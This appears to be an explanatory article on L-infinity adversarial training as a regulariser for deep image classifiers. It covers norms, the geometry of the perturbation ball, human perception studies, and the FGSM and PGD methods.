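# L-infinity adversarial training as a regulariser for deep image classifiers

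## Image classifiers, training loss and regularisation

L-infinity adversarial training is a way of training neural networks to classify images. It searches for the small change to each labelled image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image with its original label, whereas ordinary training uses the unchanged image. "L-infinity" means that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, epsilon. The method is mainly intended to make classifiers resist deliberate tampering, but it also acts as a regulariser, meaning roughly that it changes which function the network learns, on unaltered images as well as altered ones.

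### Images, scores and loss

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. Listing these numbers in order turns the image into a vector. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels and becomes a vector x with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, where one storage step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than this step, because the file discards them.

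A deep classifier is a function from such a vector to a list of scores, one for each class. It consists of layers, most of which multiply their input by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then apply a simple nonlinear function. Write w for all the weights together and z₁, …, z_K for the scores. The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

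The cross-entropy loss on an image with correct class y is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. It never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, which matters for weight decay.

Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the N training images small:

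L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of images, computes the derivative of their loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

The same calculus also works with the weights held fixed and the pixels free. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel values is the input gradient, g. It has one coordinate per pixel value, whose sign gives the direction in which to shift that value to raise the loss, and whose size gives the rate. For a small change δ to the image,

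ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the inner product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results.

### Training error and test error

A classifier is useful only if it works on images outside its training set, so researchers hold some images back and measure the error on those. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) defines generalisation error as the difference between training error and test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why the two differ. The training error of a classifier fixed in advance would be a fair estimate of its error on new data, but a learning algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the training images, so the same images are used both to fit the classifier and to evaluate it.

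A deep network that fits its training set perfectly may do well on test images or no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. With the true labels and no regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one, the same network again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

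### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures the size of a vector. For the vector v = (2, −3, 6), the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so here it is 6. If v were a change to an image with three values, its L-infinity norm would still be 6 even if the other two values also changed by 6. The L-infinity ball of radius epsilon around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most epsilon in each value.

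Every norm has a partner, its dual norm. The dual norm of v is the largest inner product v·u that any vector u of norm at most one can achieve:

‖v‖\* = max { v·u : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

Under an L-infinity limit, each coordinate of u lies between −1 and 1. The best u matches the signs of v, so u = (1, −1, 1), which gives 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, the L1 norm of v. L1 is therefore the dual of L-infinity. Under an L2 limit, the best u points along v, so u = v/7, which gives 49/7 = 7, the L2 norm of v. L2 is therefore its own dual. Under an L1 limit, the best u puts all its weight on the largest coordinate of v, so u = (0, 0, 1), which gives 6, the L-infinity norm of v.

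The loss at a perturbed input x + δ is approximately ℓ(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no coordinate of δ may exceed epsilon in absolute value, the largest possible g·δ is epsilon times the L1 norm of g, which is the dual of the L-infinity norm. For g = (2, −3, 6) and epsilon = 8/255, this is 11 × 8/255, or about 0.35. An L2 limit of the same size would allow only 7 × 8/255, or about 0.22.

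### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph by shifting its pixel values by the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit encoding. The shift followed the signs of the input gradient and was invisible to a person.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, Szegedy's team also reported that training on such examples could regularise a network, but finding each example took too much computation for the method to be practical at the time.

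### Three senses of "regulariser"

"Regularise" in a finding like that can mean three things. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017) note in *Regularization for Deep Learning* that the older neural-network literature used the word only for a penalty term in the loss, and that it later came to cover almost anything intended to improve test results. Theorists have since added a third meaning, in which a regulariser is whatever determines the choice between solutions that fit the data equally well. The three meanings often coincide, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

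In the **test-error sense**, a method is a regulariser if it lowers the error on unmodified test images. Whether it does varies with the network and the data, so it has to be measured. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, is the most familiar candidate. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case below.

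| Network | Random crops of training images | Test accuracy without weight decay (%) | Test accuracy with weight decay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.31 | 89.05 |
| Inception | no | 85.75 | 86.03 |
| AlexNet | yes | 79.66 | 81.22 |
| AlexNet | no | 76.07 | 77.36 |
| Three-layer perceptron | no | 52.39 | 53.35 |
| One-layer perceptron | no | 50.51 | 50.39 |

Weight decay raised AlexNet's test accuracy by more than a percentage point but barely changed Inception's, where the differences are so small that their sign may mean little. Without weight decay, random cropping, which gives the network more varied images, raised each network's accuracy by about 3.5 points.

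The effect of dropout varies more. At each training step, dropout sets every neuron's output to zero with some fixed probability, and at test time all neurons are active. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied it to a small vision transformer, ViT-T, on the ImageNet collection of 1.2 million photographs, and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.9%. The network was small for so much data and already had trouble fitting it. When Liu and colleagues used dropout only in the early phase of training, accuracy rose to 74.3% and the final training loss fell from 3.443 to 3.394. This is hard to reconcile with the textbook account, in which a regulariser worsens the fit to the training set but improves results on the test set.

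In the **penalty sense**, a method is a regulariser if training with it is equivalent to minimising L(w) + R, where R is an explicit penalty. The equivalence can hold exactly, approximately or not at all. It holds exactly for weight decay under stochastic gradient descent. The penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖₂² and its derivative is λw, so each step with learning rate η subtracts ηλw from the weights, and this shrinkage gives the method its name. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the step, adding the penalty to the loss is no longer equivalent to shrinking the weights directly.

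Dropout does not look like a penalty, since all it does is add noise. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, it is one all the same. Leaving aside a constant, the loss of such a model with weights β has the form A(x·β) − y(x·β), where A is a convex function. Dropout replaces the features x with a noisy version whose average is still x. The second part of the loss is linear in x, so averaging over the noise leaves it unchanged. The first part is convex, so averaging raises it. The amount by which it rises is the penalty, and the label y appears nowhere in it. For logistic regression with dropout probability d, the penalty is approximately

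½ · d/(1−d) · Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) xᵢⱼ² βⱼ²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i.

Under this formula, dropout does not penalise the weight βⱼ on examples where feature j is zero, so it should do well when the informative features are rare. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 rare informative features among 1,000 useless ones. On test cases where some of the rare features were active, dropout reached an accuracy of 0.73, against 0.66 for an ordinary L2 penalty. The equivalence is harder to establish for deep networks, but work on it continues. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) derives a deterministic penalty to replace the random noise in transformers, and finds that it matches or beats ordinary dropout on tasks that include image classification.

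Many functions can fit the same training set. In the selection sense, a regulariser is a method that changes which of them training arrives at. Zhao gives an example of a linear model with two weights and one training example, with features (1, 2) and target 1. Any non-negative weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it perfectly. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (1/5, 2/5), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1/2). On a new input (1, 0), the L2 solution predicts 0.2 and the L1 solution predicts 0, so the choice of norm affects the model's predictions away from its training data.

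This can happen without an added penalty. Gradient descent on w₁ and w₂, started from zero, converges to the L2 solution. If each weight is instead written as a square, gradient descent on the square roots from a very small starting point approaches the L1 solution. Zhao calls such preferences implicit regularisation and warns that they do not guarantee good test performance. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) reports that test error kept falling as networks grew past the size needed to fit the training set, even without an explicit regulariser, and suggests that the optimiser had a regularising effect.

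Weight decay is a regulariser in two senses, since it adds an exact penalty to the loss and often lowers test error. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to doubt that the penalty is what lowers the error. They trained residual networks with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to a common value. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. They propose that weight decay works by stopping the weights from growing, which keeps the cross-entropy from approaching zero and so lets the randomness of gradient descent keep steering the network towards better solutions. Part of this explanation is, as they say, a conjecture. They also conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser,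 which is a strong claim to base on experiments with a few architectures. The runs do establish, however, that the value of the penalised loss does not determine the test error. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) also examines training dynamics, and finds that weight decay slows the rise in the curvature of the loss surface during training.

Kukačka and colleagues list adversarial training among the regularisers that act through the data, alongside dropout and random noise, but it chooses its alterations by optimisation rather than at random. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) distinguishes the regularising effect of adversarial training, meaning better accuracy on the original test data, from robustness to adversarial examples. It describes the regularising effect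 of altering only the input image as a marginal by-product. This judgement concerns test error, so a method whose effect is marginal in this sense could still impose a large penalty or select a very different function.

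## The L-infinity ball around an image

How large a penalty adversarial training imposes, and which function it selects, depends on the altered images it may choose from. Take an image x with d pixel values on the scale from 0 to 1, and a radius epsilon, written ε. The L-infinity ball around x, restricted to valid images, is the set

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i }.

The first condition limits the L-infinity norm of the change, δ = x′ − x, to ε. The second is needed because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

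Each pixel value can change by up to ε, however much the others change. At ε = 8/255, a value stored as 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, while a value stored as 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. Even if we count only whole-number values, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image with no values near the ends of the range contains 17³⁰⁷² images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

### Corners and usual radii

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the ball as a hypercube with sides of length 2ε. A d-dimensional hypercube has 2ᵈ corners, or about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. At each corner, every pixel value has changed by the full ε. Where the loss is roughly linear in the pixel values, the change that increases it most matches the signs of the input gradient, so it ends at or near a corner.

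The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. For the cube around a CIFAR-10 image, reducing ε by 1% leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A random point in the cube therefore almost certainly changes at least one value by nearly ε. But its average change per value is only ε/2, so it is still far from any corner.

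The conventional radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the CIFAR-10 value, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses the ImageNet value. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the exact value matters less than keeping it the same across studies, so that researchers can compare a new attack or defence with earlier ones.

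| Collection | Pixel values per image (d) | Usual radius | Radius in steps of 1/255 | L2 length of a change to a corner | L1 length of a change to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

A radius is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the pixel values. Many networks first subtract each colour channel's average and divide by its standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a radius of 4/255, or 0.016, becomes 0.063 after this step. Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images that they had preprocessed to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their figure is not directly comparable with 8/255. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which tests classifiers of images made from financial data, avoids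 the problem by always stating the radius, which is at most 1/255, on raw values from 0 to 1.

### Comparison with L1 and L2 balls

The L1 and L2 norms belong to a family. For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the L-infinity norm is the limit as p grows. At a corner of the cube, all d coordinates have absolute value ε, so the Lp norm is

(d · εᵖ)^(1/p) = ε · d^(1/p).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gives √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in L2 and 3072 × 8/255 ≈ 96 in L1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use the same formula to set matching radii for different norms:

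ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p).

When a change is spread evenly across the pixel values, the rescaling keeps the size of the change to each value constant. It also preserves the average ratio of the image's L2 length to that of the change, across norms and image sizes. For example, if every value in a grey image is 0.5, the ratio at a corner of the ball is 0.5√d / (ε√d) = 0.5/ε, which is about 16 at ε = 8/255 for any image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the rescaled radius could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, but they leave the search for a norm that reflects perception to others.

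The rescaling does not preserve how far a change can concentrate on a few pixels. The L2 ball of radius 1.74 is the smallest that contains the whole cube, but it also contains changes that take three values from 0 to 1. In practice, researchers use much smaller L1 and L2 balls. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) gives the usual CIFAR-10 radii as 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, which allow the following changes.

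| Ball | Radius | Change per value if all 3,072 change equally, in steps of 1/255 | Largest change to a single value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 127.5 |
| L1 | 12 | 1.0 | 255 |

None of these balls contains another. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that when an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball have equal volume, the fraction they share goes to zero as d grows. For CIFAR-10 the bound on that fraction is 10⁻⁵⁷⁸. Two-dimensional drawings are misleading here, because a circle and a square of equal area mostly overlap. The overlap shrinks in high dimensions because distances from the centre hardly vary. A random point in the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.00, with a standard deviation below 0.01, but the L2 ball of equal volume has a radius of about 0.84.

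Volume is a poor guide to where adversarial examples are. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) points out that most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L-infinity ball. Yet on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, none of the adversarial examples found by an L1 attack were inside the L-infinity ball. L1 attacks concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels, which almost never happens at a random point in the L1 ball. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training under one norm protects against attacks under another.

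### Hard cases

Some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image show what the definition includes at a radius of 8/255.

Brightening the whole image by 8/255 keeps it inside the L-infinity ball, although all 3,072 values change and the change has an L2 length of about 1.739. Turning one black pixel white moves the image far outside the ball because three values change by 1. That change has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.732, so it just fits inside the L2 ball of radius 1.739 that encloses the L-infinity ball. A person would probably say both images show the same picture as the original.

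Moving the image sideways by one pixel also usually takes it outside the ball, because this replaces each value with its neighbour's, and the two differ by much more than 8/255 at any sharp edge. Only a very smooth image, such as a faint gradient, would stay inside. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) notes that small rotations and translations look much the same to a person but are large in any Lp norm. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and translated every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and found that none of the transformed images fell within the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity limits.

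The definition fails at a radius of 0.5 or more. Every pixel value from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of the middle, so the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image, which no classifier can label correctly for two classes at once. Smaller radii already cause problems on MNIST, where nearly all pixel values are close to 0 or 1. A radius of 0.3 can reduce the contrast between ink and paper from 1 to 0.4, and a radius of 0.4 can reduce it to 0.2.

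### The sensor-precision argument

The original justification for the L-infinity limit was the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one storage step. It rests on three premises:

1. An 8-bit image file discards all information below 1/255 of the range of each pixel value.
2. If every coordinate of a change is smaller than this precision, the camera or the file cannot register the change.
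3. Where classes are well separated, two inputs that the camera or file cannot tell apart belong to the same class.

The argument settles both the norm and the radius, since a limit on every coordinate is a limit on the largest one.

The second premise is not quite right, because a very small change can push a value across a rounding threshold if it was just below it. If the whole scene brightens by half a step, about half of the stored values go up by one, so the file records the change. This flaw is minor, because no one would expect such a shift to alter the class. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects more broadly that the choice of norm is "reasonable but arbitrary". It argues that the size of a change to a human observer depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change to any of them.

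More seriously, the argument supports a radius of about 1/255, and the usual radii are 4, 8 and 76.5 times that. Goodfellow and colleagues justified their radius of 0.25 on MNIST separately. They argued that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to tolerate variation over a range 0.5 wide, and that people can still read the altered digits. That reasoning does not apply to photographs, where intermediate pixel values hold much of the information.

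Later work mostly appealed to human perception instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted a set of allowed changes that captures perceptual similarity. They adopted the L-infinity ball as a natural choice, but called better notions of similarity an important direction for future research. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification.

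### What people can see

Sen and colleagues tested the assumption that the L-infinity norm matches human perception. They showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and asked them to increase a change step by step until they could just notice it. After screening for attention, they kept data from 42 people. If the norm matched perception, the threshold for a given photograph would be the same whatever the shape of the change, but it varied widely.

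| Photograph | Values changed | Median threshold, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | All channels in a central rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | All channels in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | 288 red values at random positions | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | All channels in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | All values | 9.5 |

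The two changes each alter 288 red values by equal amounts, so at any given step they have the same Lp norm for every p. People still noticed the change around the eyes much sooner, so no Lp norm alone can predict how visible a change is. Patterns that follow the input gradient can be even easier to see. For the panda, the median threshold for an FGSM pattern, which follows the gradient's signs, had an L1 length of 1,068,581 steps over 268,203 values, or about 4 steps per value, the same as the usual ImageNet radius. Participants could flip back to the original photograph, which probably made them more sensitive than someone who sees only the altered version.

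LPIPS, a widely used alternative, measures the distance between two images by comparing the activity they produce inside a trained neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human judgements of how visible different attacks were. Changes with the same L-infinity limit can have very different LPIPS distances. *VeilLens* (2026) compared two attacks on street photographs at 8/255 and found that one had 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other, because it altered 99.3% of the pixels while the other altered 61.3%.

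*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for its attacks at 8/255, compared with 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it. Such a crop would normally fall well outside the ball, so the L-infinity norm distinguishes two changes that LPIPS rates as about equally large. A minority of the attacked images were noticeably different on close inspection.

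### Points that change the label

Visibility may be the wrong basis for choosing ε. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls it a common misconception that the changes should be small in order to be imperceptible. The ball lets researchers test classifiers on unlabelled images by copying the label of a known image to the points around it. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class.

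Goodfellow uses MNIST to argue that the L-infinity norm suits this purpose better than L2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per value had an L2 length of 4.8 and left the digit readable. But the closest pair of digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart in L2. An L2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include other digits. In the L-infinity norm the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair were 0.76 apart. The limit on each value prevents an attacker from using the whole budget to erase one stroke or draw another. (The comparison leaves out the digit 1, because many 1s look like 7s.)

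A distance of 0.76 between digits in the collection does not guarantee that every image within 0.3 of a digit keeps its label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched the ball for images that people would label differently. For each of 100 test digits, their program looked for the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, then moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One author also edited 50 digits by hand. The team then asked 40 people to label the results and counted an image as a success when at least 70% agreed on a new label.

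| Radius | Label changed, automated search (%) | Label changed, edited by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball is wrong at the points where the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original labels, many of which no longer applied to the changed images.

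Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. On automatically generated examples at radius 0.3 whose human label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The sample is small, but agreement also fell as the training radius increased.

A better distance would not easily solve the problem. An ideal distance would always place an image closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled example.

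The photographic examples that Tramèr and colleagues cite use larger radii than usual: 25/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10, and 16/255 on ImageNet, where a change made a cat look like a shower curtain. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

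Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from this that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. All three raters were members of the research team, and they also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so the attack does not account for the whole shortfall. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to explain 727 invalid images by careless labelling alone. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at 8/255 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, but gives no count. In one of them, a house came to look like a road.

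### The ball as a minimum requirement

The ball is easier to defend as a minimum requirement than as a model of perception. If the true label is the same throughout a ball, a classifier whose prediction changes anywhere inside it has made a mistake. This argument requires a constant label, but the ball need not contain every harmless change. The argument is very strong at a radius of 1/255 and fairly strong at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where most images seem to keep their labels even under attack, but it fails at 0.4 on MNIST.

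The ball is also convenient to work with because each pixel value has its own independent limit, so a program can bring any image back into the ball by clipping each value separately. Mądry and colleagues value the ball because it sets a precise goal, since no allowed change can fool the network if the loss is small at every point of the ball. Goodfellow defends it more modestly, as a "toy game" that is clear and difficult enough for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security problems.

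Meeting the requirement does not make a classifier categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time on images designed to make them disagree with another classifier. This rate partly reflects the design, because only one of two disagreeing classifiers can match a person's choice. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

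When adversarial training is used as a regulariser, images in the ball that no longer fit the original label matter during training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks on training images can also produce such images. Adversarial training keeps the original label, so on these images it teaches the network to ignore changes that people would use to tell the classes apart.

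## Maximising the loss inside the ball

For each training image, adversarial training has to find the point in the ball where the network's loss is highest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding this point exactly is NP-hard, so every practical method approximates it. The choice of approximation affects what the network learns, because training can lower the loss either by making the network classify every point in the ball correctly or by changing the network so that the search fails to find high-loss points.

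### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues put the goal into one formula, a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min over w of (1/N) Σᵢ max { ℓ(w, x′, yᵢ) : x′ in B(xᵢ) }.

The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches the ball around one training image. The outer minimisation changes the weights to lower the losses at the points found. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. Because the maximum is inside the sum, each image needs its own search, and the result goes out of date once the weights change.

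The original image belongs to its own ball, so the highest loss in the ball is never below the loss on the original. Write G for the difference:

G(w, x, y) = max { ℓ(w, x′, y) : x′ in B(x) } − ℓ(w, x, y) ≥ 0.

The objective then equals the ordinary training loss L(w) plus the average of G over the training images. Exact adversarial training is therefore a regulariser in the penalty sense for any network, though the penalty is unusual because it depends on the images and labels as well as the weights. For deep networks G has no simple formula, and the methods below only estimate it.

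### One step: FGSM

The cheapest estimate treats the loss as linear inside the ball, so that a change δ raises it by g·δ, where g is again the input gradient of the loss. Each δᵢ appears in only one term of this inner product and has its own limit, so the best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Clipping then keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The clipped point still maximises the linearised loss, because each value moves as far as it can in the direction that increases it. Without clipping, the estimated rise in the loss is ε times the L1 norm of g.

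FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. For g = (2, −3, 6) and a radius of 8/255, it changes the three values by +8/255, −8/255 and +8/255, and it would do the same for g = (0.001, −3, 6). FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) therefore estimate that one epoch of FGSM training (one pass through the training set) takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

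If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, FGSM finds the true maximum. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, but FGSM steps all the way to a corner of the ball using only the gradient at the centre.

### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Set δ to zero, or draw each coordinate at random between −ε and ε.
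2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of that gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel value of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Suppose one coordinate of the perturbation starts at +3/255 and its gradient stays negative. In units of 1/255, its values after each step are 1, −1, −3, −5, −7, −8 and −8. The sixth step would take it to −9, but clipping returns it to the edge of the ball, where it stays.

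Seven PGD steps of size 2 move a coordinate by at most 14, but the ball is 16 wide, so a coordinate that starts above +6 cannot reach −8. PGD can also stop short of the edge. If the gradient's sign flips whenever the coordinate passes −2, the coordinate stays near −2, which FGSM cannot reach.

Each step of the maximisation requires a gradient computation. When Wong and colleagues ran the public training code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware, training the CIFAR-10 network took nearly 83 hours. On a smaller network, with faster learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, PGD training took 69 minutes and FGSM training took 12.

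### Updating the weights

After the search, training takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, as though the point found were a fixed training image. This seems to leave something out, because a change in the weights also moves the worst point. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, explains why the movement does not matter. Let φ(w) be the highest loss in the ball around x. If x + δ\* is the only point that reaches it, then

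∇φ(w) = ∇_w ℓ(w, x + δ\*, y), with δ\* held fixed.

At a maximum, no small allowed movement of δ raises the loss to first order. So when a small change in the weights shifts the worst point, that shift contributes nothing to first order, and only the direct effect of the weights remains.

The theorem assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is continuous and that the search finds a true maximum. Neither assumption holds for deep networks. Common components such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have kinks where the derivative jumps, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD finds only local maxima, but they argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the step still lowers the loss there. This guarantee is weaker because the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

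Ties for the highest loss cause a subtler problem. Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem that a gradient descent step on the weights, computed at any one worst point, lowers the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises it, whatever the learning rate. To see how, suppose two points in the ball share the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 1) and (−2, 1). Moving the weights along −(1, 1) lowers the loss at the first point at a rate of 2 but raises it at the second at a rate of 1, so the maximum goes up. Moving them along (0, −1) lowers both losses.

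*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making a network less sensitive to one may make it more sensitive to others. Latorre and colleagues address this by averaging the gradients of several adversarial examples, using the weights that give the steepest descent. In the calculation above, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give an average gradient of (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

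Exact ties are presumably rare, but near ties cause the same problem when the step has a finite length. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that near ties are common. Even so, Latorre and colleagues report that plain PGD training does better than their method on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling layer, and that current theory cannot explain why.

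The outer minimisation can fail even when the inner maximisation is exact. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) study logistic regression, where FGSM finds the true maximum. They prove that for any radius and any number of training steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent with a constant learning rate stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible loss. The loss also rises at infinitely many steps, whereas in ordinary training of the same model it eventually falls at every step. The case for the usual weight update is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss on training images fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

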